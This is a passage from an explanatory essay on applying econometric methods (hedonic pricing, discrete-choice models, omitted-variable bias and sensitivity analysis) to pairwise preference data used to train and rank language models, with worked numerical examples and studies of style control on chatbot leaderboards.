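Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, used the US Clean Air Act to avoid this problem. The law imposed strict rules on polluters in counties where the concentration of airborne particulates exceeded a federal ceiling. Pollution fell substantially in those counties, and house prices rose. Chay and Greenstone used a county's regulatory status as an instrument for its pollution, so their estimate depends on pollution differences associated with the regulation rather than on every difference between clean and dirty places.

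Chay and Greenstone estimate an elasticity of house values with respect to particulates of between −0.20 and −0.35, which implies that a 10% reduction in particulates raises house values by roughly 2% to 3.5%. Comparisons across counties, and of the same counties over time, gave results that depended much more on the details of the regression. Some had what they call the "perverse" sign, with higher house values where the air was dirtier. They associate the regulation with a $45 billion increase in house values in the affected counties between 1970 and 1980.

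The method assumes that the regulation affected house prices only by changing air quality. If the regulation also eliminated jobs at the regulated plants, the estimate would include some of the effect of those job losses. But this assumption concerns one known event, whereas an ordinary regression needs an assumption about every unmeasured difference between counties.

An equivalent event for preference data would be a company telling one of its models, on a known date, to stop using headings. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, the change in the model's win rate would show how much headings had mattered.

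### Where the analogy with preference data holds

| | House sales | Pairwise preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A price | A choice between two responses |
| Who produces the bundles | Builders, councils and neighbours | Language models responding to a prompt |
| What the chooser gives up | Other spending | The other response |
| How choosers meet the bundles | They search the market | A system usually selects the pair |
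| Qualities often missing from the data | Kerb appeal, local crime | Correctness, relevance to the prompt |

Rosen's assumption that buyers cannot take packages apart fits AI responses well. A rater who likes the facts in one answer and the layout of the other still has to choose one answer. Suppliers, in this case language models, also determine which packages exist. If a model has learned to use headings whenever it gives a detailed answer, the correlation between headings and detail in the dataset comes from the model, not the raters.

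Rosen also assumes that all buyers perceive the same amount of each characteristic, even if they value it differently. That's reasonable for floor area but less realistic for responses, because many raters cannot tell whether an answer about tax law is correct. A small attribute weight on accuracy could mean that raters don't care about accuracy or that they can't recognise it, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

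The analogy breaks down because raters face no prices. Rosen's derivation relies on a buyer who could have paid slightly more for slightly more of an attribute, and who stopped when the extra was no longer worth the money. Raters have no budget to divide and see only two options, so their choice gives an inequality (this response seemed at least as good as that one) instead of an exact marginal value.

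Preference data is in one respect easier to interpret than hedonic prices, which depend on sellers' costs as well as buyers' tastes. Language models determine which responses are compared, but once a pair is on the screen, the choice depends on the rater. Sorting is also weaker, because raters don't usually search for the responses they see, although they influence them when they write their own prompts.

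### Discrete choice and unobserved quality

Economists have another set of methods for data in which people pick from a few options. These discrete-choice models are a closer match for preference data than hedonic regression is. Daniel McFadden developed the standard version in 1974. Each option has a utility made up of a part that depends on its measured attributes, v, and a random part, ε, and people choose the option with the highest total. A rater then chooses A over B when

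v(A) + ε(A) > v(B) + ε(B)

that is, when the random advantage of B is smaller than the measured advantage of A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out how the distribution of ε determines the model. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF. Normally distributed noise gives a different model, called Thurstone–Mosteller.

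*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, back to McFadden's work. The survey warns that optimising for preferences does not measure people's welfare unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning it corresponds to something in an explicit account of how people choose.

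In 1995 Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published a model of the US car market that allows for quality the researcher cannot see. In simplified form, the utility of a car to a buyer is

utility = (weights × measured characteristics) − (weight × price) + ξ + noise

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) represents everything about the car that buyers value and the data omit, such as styling or reputation. Manufacturers know about these qualities and charge more for them, so price tends to be high when ξ is high. A regression that ignores ξ will then make buyers seem less bothered by price than they are.

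Length can similarly stand in for quality in preference data. If language models' better answers tend to be longer, a regression that doesn't account for quality will overstate how much raters like length.

The economists' solution carries over only in part to preference data. Thousands of people buy the same model of car, so its market share is a good measure of its overall appeal. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes could work out that appeal first and then explain it by the car's characteristics, with ξ as the part left unexplained. They still needed instruments for price, so they used the characteristics of competing cars, which affect what a manufacturer can charge.

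An AI response often appears in only one comparison, which is too little to measure its appeal. The language model that wrote it usually appears in many, so a researcher can give each model its own constant in the regression. This removes the average difference in quality between models, but not the differences in quality among one model's answers, which may be correlated with length.

### Why weights from different datasets are hard to compare

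Discrete-choice models also show why the size of an attribute weight is hard to interpret. Let s stand for the amount of noise in people's choices. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / s))

Doubling both s and every difference in v leaves this probability unchanged, so choices cannot determine the two separately. Statistical software sets s to 1, so the attribute weight it reports is the strength of the taste divided by the noise.

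Suppose raters in two datasets have the same taste for directness, with strength 1, but the noise is 1 in the first dataset and 2 in the second. The estimated weights will be 1 and 0.5. When two responses differ only in directness, the more direct one will win 73% of the time in the first dataset and 62% in the second. A researcher who compared the weights would conclude that the second group cared half as much about directness. Restating the weights as win-rate changes doesn't help, because noise shrinks those as well.

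Noise here means anything that affects choices but is missing from the regression, including careless clicking, disagreement among raters, and unmeasured attributes. An unmeasured attribute can shrink the weight on the attribute of interest even when the two are uncorrelated.

Suppose the weight on directness is 1, and an unmeasured attribute adds or subtracts 2 from the log-odds with equal probability, regardless of which response is more direct. The direct response wins 95.3% of the time when the unmeasured attribute is in its favour and 26.9% when it is not, for an average of 61.1%. A regression on directness alone would therefore give a weight of 0.45, the log-odds of that average, instead of 1. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out an uncorrelated attribute would not change the expected weight. A weight in a logistic regression can therefore grow when a researcher adds an uncorrelated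 attribute, because less noise is left over.

This affects how to read the win-rate changes that Movva and colleagues published. Some effects in Community Alignment (−48 points for prose, for instance) are larger than any listed for LMArena. The raters in Community Alignment may have had stronger tastes. But one language model wrote all four responses to each prompt there, so the responses may also have differed in fewer unmeasured ways, leaving less noise. The same caution applies when comparing LLM judges with people, since a single judge may choose more consistently than a crowd. A change of sign is stronger evidence of a difference in taste, because more noise of this kind would shrink an effect but not reverse it.

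Taking the ratio of two weights avoids the problem if the same noise applies to both, because the noise cancels out. Economists usually divide by the weight on price, which converts the other weights into money. *PriceBench* (2026) does this for 28 language models acting as booking agents, estimating their willingness to pay in dollars from their bookings. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does the same for language models choosing between hypothetical options, and compares the results with an earlier study of people. The models were willing to pay less than people for a higher floor. Greater consistency in the models' choices would not by itself explain that gap, because consistency affects the weights on floor and price equally.

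Preference data have no price, but another attribute, such as length, can take its place. Suppose one dataset gives headings a weight of 0.6 and each additional 100 words a weight of 0.2, while a second gives 0.3 and 0.1. Headings are worth 300 extra words in both datasets, even though their weight is half as large in the second. But if the weight on length partly reflects thoroughness, every value measured in extra words will be wrong, and if that weight is close to zero, small errors in it will change the ratio greatly.

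The results also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) still assumes that choices depend on a difference in rewards, but it uses the data to estimate the curve that converts this difference into a probability. This guards against errors from assuming the wrong curve. The rewards still have no natural unit, because stretching their scale and adjusting the curve to match would give the same choice probabilities.

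People can also choose something reliably without valuing it highly. If two responses differ only by one typo, nearly everyone may pick the clean version, and the Bradley-Terry model will then assign it a far higher reward, even though few people would pay much for the correction. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that the model's assumptions about the strength of preferences do not match real data. It proves that no training method that uses only the order of people's preferences can reliably select the model they would most prefer, because such a method cannot weigh a small improvement on one prompt against a large loss on another.

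That paper collected over 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for particular responses, and found that training on the strength of preferences improved alignment with what people wanted. Regressing such amounts on the responses' attributes would come close to a hedonic regression, with weights in dollars that researchers could compare more easily across datasets. But people would still be pricing whole responses, so the bundles would need to vary enough for the regression to separate the effects of their attributes.

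## What happens when a valued attribute is left out?

When a regression leaves out an attribute that raters value, such as accuracy, the coefficients on correlated attributes, such as length, include part of its effect. In a linear regression, a formula gives the size of this omitted-attribute bias.

### The formula

To keep the algebra linear, suppose that raters report on a continuous scale how much better response A is than response B. Their ratings depend on how the two responses differ in length and accuracy:

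rating = b × length + c × accuracy + noise

Here b and c are the true weights, and the noise is unrelated to either attribute. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, length predicts part of the difference in accuracy:

accuracy = s × length + remainder

The slope s comes from regressing accuracy on length, which leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with length. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

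rating = (b + c × s) × length + c × remainder + noise

The last two terms are uncorrelated with length, so a regression on length alone estimates b + c × s. In words:

estimated weight = true weight + (omitted attribute's weight × slope of the omitted attribute on the included one)

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". If accuracy is omitted when estimating the effect of length, the impact is how much accuracy matters to raters, and the imbalance is how much more accurate the longer responses are.

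Suppose the differences in length and accuracy each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, which makes the slope 0.6 as well. If the true weights are 0.2 for length and 1.0 for accuracy, a regression on length alone gives

0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8

which is four times the true weight. If raters in fact dislike long answers, with a true weight of −0.3, the regression gives −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3. A developer who trusted this number would conclude that raters want longer answers, when they would prefer the same accuracy in fewer words.

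The bias is zero if raters don't care about the omitted attribute or if that attribute is uncorrelated with length. The bias can also make a weight too small. If raters like confidence but careful answers sound less confident, a regression that leaves out confidence will understate how much raters value care. The one-feature regressions that Movva and colleagues published could be wrong in either direction.

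### The extra effect in logistic regression

Preference data usually record a choice instead of a rating, so researchers use logistic regression. In logistic regression, an omitted attribute also acts as noise and shrinks the weights on the other attributes.

If the differences in length and accuracy follow normal distributions, a good approximation is

logistic weight ≈ linear weight / √(1 + 0.35 × v)

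where v is the variance that accuracy adds to the log-odds beyond what length predicts. In the example, v is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the weight of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.72. In the last row of the table, length and accuracy are uncorrelated, so only the shrinkage remains.

| Correlation of length and accuracy | True weight on length | Linear regression on length alone | Logistic regression on length alone |
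|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The sociologist Carina Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, therefore warns against comparing log-odds between models with different variables, and *Log Odds and Ends* makes the same point about odds ratios.

This complicates the common check of adding a control to see whether the weight changes. In the example, adding accuracy lowers the logistic weight on length from 0.72 to 0.2. This 0.52 drop understates the bias of 0.6, because adding accuracy also undoes the shrinkage. The bias and shrinkage can even cancel. If the correlation is 0.1 and the true weight on length is 0.63, a logistic regression gives about 0.63 with or without accuracy, although raters care more about accuracy than about length.

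Within a single dataset, measuring effects as changes in win rate avoids the shrinkage. If an omitted attribute is uncorrelated with directness, the direct response wins equally often on average whether or not the regression includes that attribute. Omitting an attribute that is correlated with directness can still bias the estimated change in win rate.

### A crude measure removes only part of the bias

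The obvious remedy is to include a measure of accuracy, but the available measures are often poor. For example, a researcher might have a language model score each response for accuracy, and the scores will contain errors. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) calls such a measure a proxy label and notes that analysts typically infer it with classifiers, word lists or topic models.

Suppose a score is the sum of true accuracy and random error, each with variance 1. Once the regression accounts for length, the variance of true accuracy falls to 0.64, while the variance of the error stays at 1. Accuracy then makes up only 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%, of the remaining variation in the score. Including the score in a linear regression therefore removes 39% of the bias in the length coefficient and leaves 61%.

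| Share of the score's variance that reflects accuracy | Estimated weight when the true weight is 0.2 | Estimated weight when the true weight is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No score included | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 90% | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −0.30 |

With the half-random score, the regression still has the wrong sign in the last column, even though the researcher could truthfully report controlling for accuracy. The score removes less of the bias when the attributes are more tightly bundled. If length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.9, it would remove only 16%, because little of the variation in accuracy would be separate from length.

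Errors that are not random can push the estimate too far the other way. Suppose a language model gives every response extra credit for length, so that its score equals accuracy + 0.5 × length. Raters' true weights are still 0.2 and 1.0, which means that

0.2 × length + 1.0 × accuracy = −0.3 × length + 1.0 × score

The researcher would conclude from the regression that raters dislike length, when they mildly like it. To correct this, the researcher would need to find out how the scores are wrong, for example by checking a sample against experts' judgements.

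### Why discovering features does not guarantee a complete list

Letting an algorithm find the features removes the need to think of every attribute in advance. But the algorithm can find only what the text's numerical representation, or embedding, contains, and that may include little information about accuracy. For example, the sentence "The president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma" was true in 2017 and false in 2019, but its embedding is the same in both years.

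Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish features that a reader can judge from the response alone, such as style and length, from those that also depend on the prompt, such as factual correctness and following instructions. Movva and colleagues embed the responses without their prompts, because including the prompts did not improve predictions of the raters' choices. They suggest this is because a response often implies the important details of the request, as when it begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. That may be true of a budget or a destination, but readers usually can't tell that an answer is false from the answer alone.

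About a fifth of the signal that a reward model trained on the text uses to predict choices is already missing from the embeddings, before the autoencoder learns any features. Across the seven datasets, the autoencoder features achieved 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance but only 67% of the reward model's, which implies that the embeddings achieved about 80% of the reward model's gain.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that failing to measure even one cause of the reward necessarily leads to omitted-variable bias. That is slightly too strong, because omitting a cause that is uncorrelated with the measured features does not bias a linear regression. But in responses written by language models, few valued attributes are likely to be uncorrelated with all the others.

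Selecting features by how well they predict choices makes the problem worse. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.0 but nobody has measured it. Raters don't care about headings, but headings have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy. Warmth has a true weight of 0.3 and is uncorrelated with both. Separate linear regressions on each feature will give headings a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 0.3. Ranking features by estimated effect will then put headings first, because it favours features that correlate strongly with a missing attribute that raters value. The penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment could be an example, since it may really be a penalty for irrelevance.

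Researchers also risk finding features that fit the quirks of one sample. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) recommends discovering features in one part of the data and estimating their effects in another. This guards against overfitting, but headings would still act as a proxy for accuracy in the second part.

### Random assignment of texts is not enough

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how people respond to speeches, advertisements and posts. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a property such as an advertisement's negativity a latent treatment, because an experimenter can change it only by changing the text. They show that unmeasured properties can bias the estimated effect of a measured one even when the experimenter assigns texts to readers at random. Negative advertisements may still differ from others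 in ways besides negativity, because randomisation only makes their readers comparable.

In their hypothetical example, negative advertisements lower turnout, and a focus on policy also affects it.

| | Turnout, not negative | Turnout, negative | Effect of negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy focus | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Policy focus | 50% | 39% | −11 points |

Half of the advertisements focus on policy, so the average effect of negativity is −8 points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is therefore 36% among people who see a negative advertisement and 46.7% among everyone else. The estimated effect would be −10.7 points, and recruiting more people would not bring it closer to −8.

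According to Fong and Grimmer, the simple comparison is right only if the unmeasured properties either have no effect on the outcome or are independent of the measured one. These are the two cases in which the omitted-attribute formula gives zero. Studies often rely on this assumption without testing it. Of 29 survey experiments using text that appeared in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, 66% had a design in which an unmeasured property could have produced the apparent effect. Similarly, showing response pairs to randomly chosen raters would not separate the effect of accuracy from that of length in preference data.

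Fong and Grimmer's study of Donald Trump's tweets is closer to work on preference data, because an algorithm found the features. It identified five features, each a group of related words, in two thirds of the tweets, and they estimated the effects on survey ratings in the remaining third. On a scale from −200 to 200, Democrats rated tweets that attacked the media or Hillary Clinton 45 points lower than tweets that did not, with the other four features held fixed.

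Fong and Grimmer suspected that part of this effect came from negative sentiment in general. When they added a measure of positive sentiment to the regression, the effect shrank by a quarter among Democrats, to −34, and from −19 to −15 among Republicans. The signs did not change, and the other features' weights moved much less. Their sentiment measure used a word list to sort tweets into only two groups, so the −34 probably still includes some of sentiment's influence.

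They argue that research on text has an advantage over other observational research because every possible confounder is in the text, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it. This works well for tone or formatting, but accuracy is harder to measure because the researcher has to compare the text with the facts.

The same difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used them to generate texts that vary in a chosen feature, and found that simple estimates of the feature's effect were still significantly biased.

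### How strong would the missing attribute have to be?

Researchers who can't measure an attribute well may still be able to argue about how strong it could be. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted attribute would have to be to overturn a finding. By the formula, accounting for an omitted attribute would reduce the estimated length weight from 0.8 to zero if the attribute's weight times its slope were 0.8. With a slope of 0.6, its weight would have to be 1.33. Accuracy has a weight of 1.0, so it accounts for 0.6 of the estimate and leaves a length weight of 0.2, which is still positive. In the version where the regression estimate is 0.3, a weight of 0.5 would be enough to reach zero, and accuracy's weight is twice that.

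Weights and slopes are hard to judge for an attribute without natural units, so Cinelli and Hazlett restate the bias in terms of shares of variation. Their robustness value is the share of the unexplained variation in both length and ratings that an omitted attribute would have to account for to reduce the estimate to zero. If f² is the variance in ratings that length explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained, then

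robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the example, suppose the noise in the ratings has a variance of 3.36, close to the 3.29 that the Bradley-Terry model implies. After a regression on length alone, the unexplained variance is 3.36 + 0.64 = 4. When the estimate is 0.8, f² is 0.64 / 4 = 0.16 and the robustness value is 33%. When it is 0.3, f² is 0.09 / 4 = 0.0225 and the robustness value is 14%.

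Accuracy accounts for 36% of the variation in length and 16% of the unexplained variation in ratings. Both shares exceed 14%, so accuracy is strong enough to overturn the estimate of 0.3, and in the example it does. Only the first share exceeds 33%, so the robustness value alone is not enough to determine whether the estimate of 0.8 would keep its sign. Cinelli and Hazlett's full formula uses both shares and gives a bias of 0.6. Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves the correct weight of 0.2.

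None of this depends on the number of records. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.006. The misleading estimate of 0.3 would then be 47 standard errors above zero, but its robustness value would still be 14%.

Whether 14% is reassuring depends on what the researcher knows about the missing attributes. Cinelli and Hazlett obtain almost the same value, 13.9%, in a study which found that people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur were more favourable to peace. Within a village, the attackers knew little about individuals, and gender was probably the main influence on whom they targeted. An omitted factor as strong as gender would still leave 77% of the estimated effect. With preference data, it would be much harder to argue that a missing attribute such as accuracy matters little to raters. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore decline to set a universal threshold for a safe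 robustness value.

Using a measured attribute to judge how much an omitted one matters also needs care, because the omission may have distorted the measured attribute's apparent strength. In one simulation, the true effect was zero, but the regression estimated 0.5 because it left out a factor exactly as strong as a measured one. An informal comparison with the measured factor suggested that an effect of 0.31 would remain after accounting for the omission, while a corrected method gave the true value of zero.

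The economist Emily Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, examines the common argument that an estimate must be sound if it barely moves when researchers add controls. A control may leave the estimate unchanged simply because it explains little. Counting typos, for example, would tell a researcher almost nothing about accuracy, so the weight on length could stay near 0.8 after adding the typo count. Oster therefore scales the movement in the weight by the movement in R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In a simplified version,

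adjusted weight ≈ w₁ − δ × (w₀ − w₁) × (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

where w₀ and R₀ are the weight and R² without controls, and w₁ and R₁ are the values with them. The researcher has to assume the other two quantities. Rmax is the R² that a regression with every relevant attribute would reach, and δ is the strength of the omitted attributes' relationship with length relative to that of the measured ones.

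Adding the half-random accuracy score to the example lowers the weight on length from 0.80 to 0.57 and raises R² from 13.8% to 19.2%. With true accuracy included, R² would be 27.6%. If Rmax is set to that value and δ to 1, the adjustment gives exactly 0.2, because errors in the score shrink its effects on the weight and on R² in the same proportion. In practice, a researcher wouldn't know that 27.6% figure. Oster suggests setting Rmax to 1.3 times R₁, a value at which at least 90% of a sample of results from randomised studies would survive the adjustment. That gives 0.32 here, which is better than 0.57 but still too high.

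Researchers usually report the value of δ at which the effect would be exactly zero, but Masten and Poirier (2022) show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that a much smaller value may be enough to reverse its sign. One δ can be consistent with several effects, so the estimate can jump past zero as δ changes. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, δ had to reach −32 to make the effect zero, but a value of 0.586 was enough to allow the opposite sign. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls are correlated with the omitted variables. They usually will be in preference data, since formatting and detail tend to accompany accuracy.

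Both Oster's method and the robustness value apply to linear regression. A researcher with pairwise choices could use them by coding each choice as 0 or 1 and fitting a linear regression, which estimates changes in the win rate directly.

Preference researchers also have some evidence about Rmax, because a reward model trained on the full text shows how predictable the choices are. On LMArena, the reward model's gain over chance was 1.08 times that of the autoencoder features, so Oster's factor of 1.3 looks large enough there. On HH-RLHF, the ratio was 3.3. These gains are in AUC, which is not on the same scale as R², but they suggest that a factor of 1.3 would leave out much of what HH-RLHF's raters were responding to.

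## Do more controls solve the problem?

An analyst who worries about a missing attribute can measure it and add it to the regression as a control. Several groups have done this with votes on public leaderboards and with the choices of doctors and scientists, and some of their estimates changed a great deal. But a control can remove part of the effect under study, and it cannot separate two attributes that almost always occur together.

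### Style control on a public leaderboard

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model one score. Some of its 2024 rankings surprised people because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did very well, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, responded with a method called style control.

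Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four differences between the responses to the regression. These were the differences in length, headers, bold elements and lists:

log-odds of A over B = score of A's model − score of B's model + (style weights × style differences)

They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference counts as 20/60, or 0.33, when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500.

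With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest style weight, and Li and colleagues call the formatting effects second-order.

They also point out that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right. The weight on length then includes part of the value of the reasoning, by the omitted-attribute formula, so style control would underrate models that write out their reasoning.

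Arena still adds style features to its regression, according to its *FAQ*, and has since tried or adopted other controls. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that adds the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the response on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a control for each bias. The ranking code is public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, so outsiders can check such choices.

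A response's screen position and speed are not properties of its text. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government and warns that voters may find faster responses more fluent or reliable. Since longer responses usually take longer to generate, a regression that omits waiting time could make voters' impatience look like a dislike of length. Fong and Grimmer's argument that every possible confounder is in the text therefore does not hold on these sites.

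### Why the model that wrote the response matters

Arena's regression contains a separate constant for each language model, which many studies of preference data leave out. The constants matter because each model bundles a style with a level of quality. Suppose that voters prefer model S to model T 73% of the time, whatever the length of the answers, and that S writes the longer answer in 90% of pairs. The longer answer will then win

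0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27% = 68%

of the time, although nobody cares about length. With a constant for each model, the regression compares the pairs in which S wrote the longer answer with the pairs in which it wrote the shorter one. S wins 73% of both, so the weight on length is zero.

Controlling for style works only if each model's style varies from answer to answer. If S always used headings and T never did, we couldn't tell from their comparisons whether S won because of its headings or its quality.

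Doctors' choices show how much the estimate for length can depend on the rest of the regression. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from two of 12 models. The preferred answers were clearly longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. Wu and colleagues then fitted a regression with a rating for each model and five style features:

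| Feature | Weight per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 |
| Length | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| Citations present | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Headers | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 |

Adding style features barely changed the model ratings, which had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings from the version without them. Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality when the other factors are held fixed. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval allows a weight of 0.32, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58%. The results also do not show whether the model ratings or the formatting features account for the weaker effect of length.

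*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) controls in more detail for which model wrote each answer. It analyses 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions. The answers came from 23 language models, and both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved documents.

Hou and colleagues use random effects in their regression. These are constants for groups of records that the fitting procedure pulls towards the average, especially when a group is small. Each model has its own constant, and so does each combination of model and question type, because a model may explain concepts well but be poor at finding papers. They also let some feature weights vary with the pair of models, the subject and the question type.

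| Feature | Win-rate change per standard deviation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 |
| Age of cited sources | +0.7 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| Length | −1.2 | −3.4 to 1.0 |
| Content missing from the other response | +4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 |

These figures are for a one-standard-deviation rise in the difference between the responses, so they are not on the same scale as those of Movva and colleagues. The ranking produced by the models' constants correlates at 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard, which suggests that the constants capture how good the models are. Hou and colleagues stress that these correlations do not show that citations cause anyone's choice.

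Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, in which GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every pair. In these comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a gain of 21.4 points. They think the contrast with SciArena likely comes from differences in the raters, the procedure and the responses. The regression may also have contributed, because the ResearchQA version doesn't include a constant for the model that wrote each response. If one of the two models wrote longer answers that raters liked for other reasons, the regression would attribute that preference to length.

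The Markdown result for LMArena may have the same weakness. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for Markdown after holding length fixed, but they did not include a constant for each model. Li and colleagues included these constants and found that formatting mattered much less than length. The two studies used different votes and measured formatting differently, so the constants may explain only part of the difference between their results.

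### When a control removes part of the effect

Adding a control changes what the other weights mean. Hou and colleagues measure the diversity of citations by their entropy, which is higher when a response spreads its citations evenly over many sources. A response that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites each of them twice. When diversity is held fixed, adding citations therefore mostly means citing the same papers again. The −3.5 points may reflect a dislike of repetition more than of citations. Citing a new paper usually raises both the number and the diversity of citations, so neither weight alone describes how raters would respond to it.

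A harder problem arises when the attribute under study affects the control. Suppose that adding one unit of detail to an answer takes 100 words. Raters value the detail itself at 0.5, in log-odds, and each extra 100 words at 0.3 because longer answers look more thorough. The full effect of adding detail is then

0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

If nothing but detail affects length, a regression without length gives detail a weight of 0.8. If length also varies for unrelated reasons, a regression that includes it can estimate the separate weights, and detail gets 0.5. Both weights are correct, but they apply to different changes. A developer who asks a model for more detail and lets its answers grow should expect the 0.8, which raises an even chance of winning to 69%. If the model has to fit the detail into the same number of words, the 0.5 applies and the chance rises to 62%.

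Holding length fixed can also make detail look better than it is. If raters find long answers tiring, so each extra 100 words is worth −0.3, and the added detail takes 100 words, then the full effect of adding it is only 0.2. The coefficient on detail in the regression with length would still be 0.5.

The weight on detail can even exceed the value of detail itself. Suppose that every 100 words of an answer are either detail, worth 0.5, or padding, worth −0.5. Length is the sum of detail and padding, so

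0.5 × detail − 0.5 × padding = 1.0 × detail − 0.5 × length

A regression on detail and length gives detail a weight of 1.0. An answer with more detail and the same length must have less padding, so this weight measures the value of replacing padding with detail. That is twice the value of adding detail while holding padding fixed.

This matters for most estimates in this field. Movva and colleagues hold length fixed in every regression, so their weights on attributes such as practical suggestions leave out whatever raters like or dislike about the extra words. Similarly, if a model wins on a leaderboard with style control because its answers are thorough, and thorough answers are longer, the adjustment attributes some of those wins to style. Clinicians on MedArena who gave a reason for their choice mentioned depth and detail more than anything else, so thoroughness is an important part of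 what such votes measure.

Leaving length out of the controls doesn't always work, because a model may also tend to write long answers regardless of how much detail they contain. Length is then partly a result of detail and partly a separate attribute that happens to accompany it. The analyst has to decide whether to measure the effect of detail with the length it usually adds or at a fixed length, and then needs data in which detail varies for reasons unrelated to the model's other tendencies.

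Controls are more convincing when they test one specific rival explanation. Movva and colleagues tested whether LMArena voters' dislike of responses that avoid sexual content was only a dislike of refusals. They ran two checks, and the preference survived both. The first added the refusal feature as a control, which works only as well as the autoencoder measures refusals. The second removed every pair with an explicit refusal, as identified by a separate language model. It therefore does not depend on the autoencoder, and it does not assume that the effects of refusing and of avoiding sexual content add together. Because the checks have different weaknesses, a mistake in either one is unlikely to explain the result. But both checks might miss responses that politely change the subject, which voters may also dislike.

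### Four assumptions behind a causal reading

For a causal reading, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require no unmeasured confounding by raters' traits, features that capture everything in the texts that affects the reward, and overlap in those features across the prompt and both responses. They also require consistency, meaning that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if shown that prompt and those two responses. Unrecorded differences, such as loading time, can undermine consistency.

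If all four conditions hold, an analyst can predict the choice between two new responses from the average choice in pairs with the same features. Without sufficient features and overlap, the analyst would need data on the exact texts, most of which appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several different settings.

Adding controls makes it more plausible that the features are sufficient, but makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations for a single response and more than a million for a pair. Each further feature multiplies the number for a pair by four. No preference dataset contains every combination, so a regression relies on an assumption to fill the gaps, usually that the effects of different attributes add up.

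Some combinations of attributes remain rare even when more data is collected. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and succinct, which language models seldom produce because completeness usually takes elaboration. A regression can still estimate how raters would judge such answers, but the estimate depends heavily on the few examples in the data and on the assumed form of the equation.

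### What strong correlation costs

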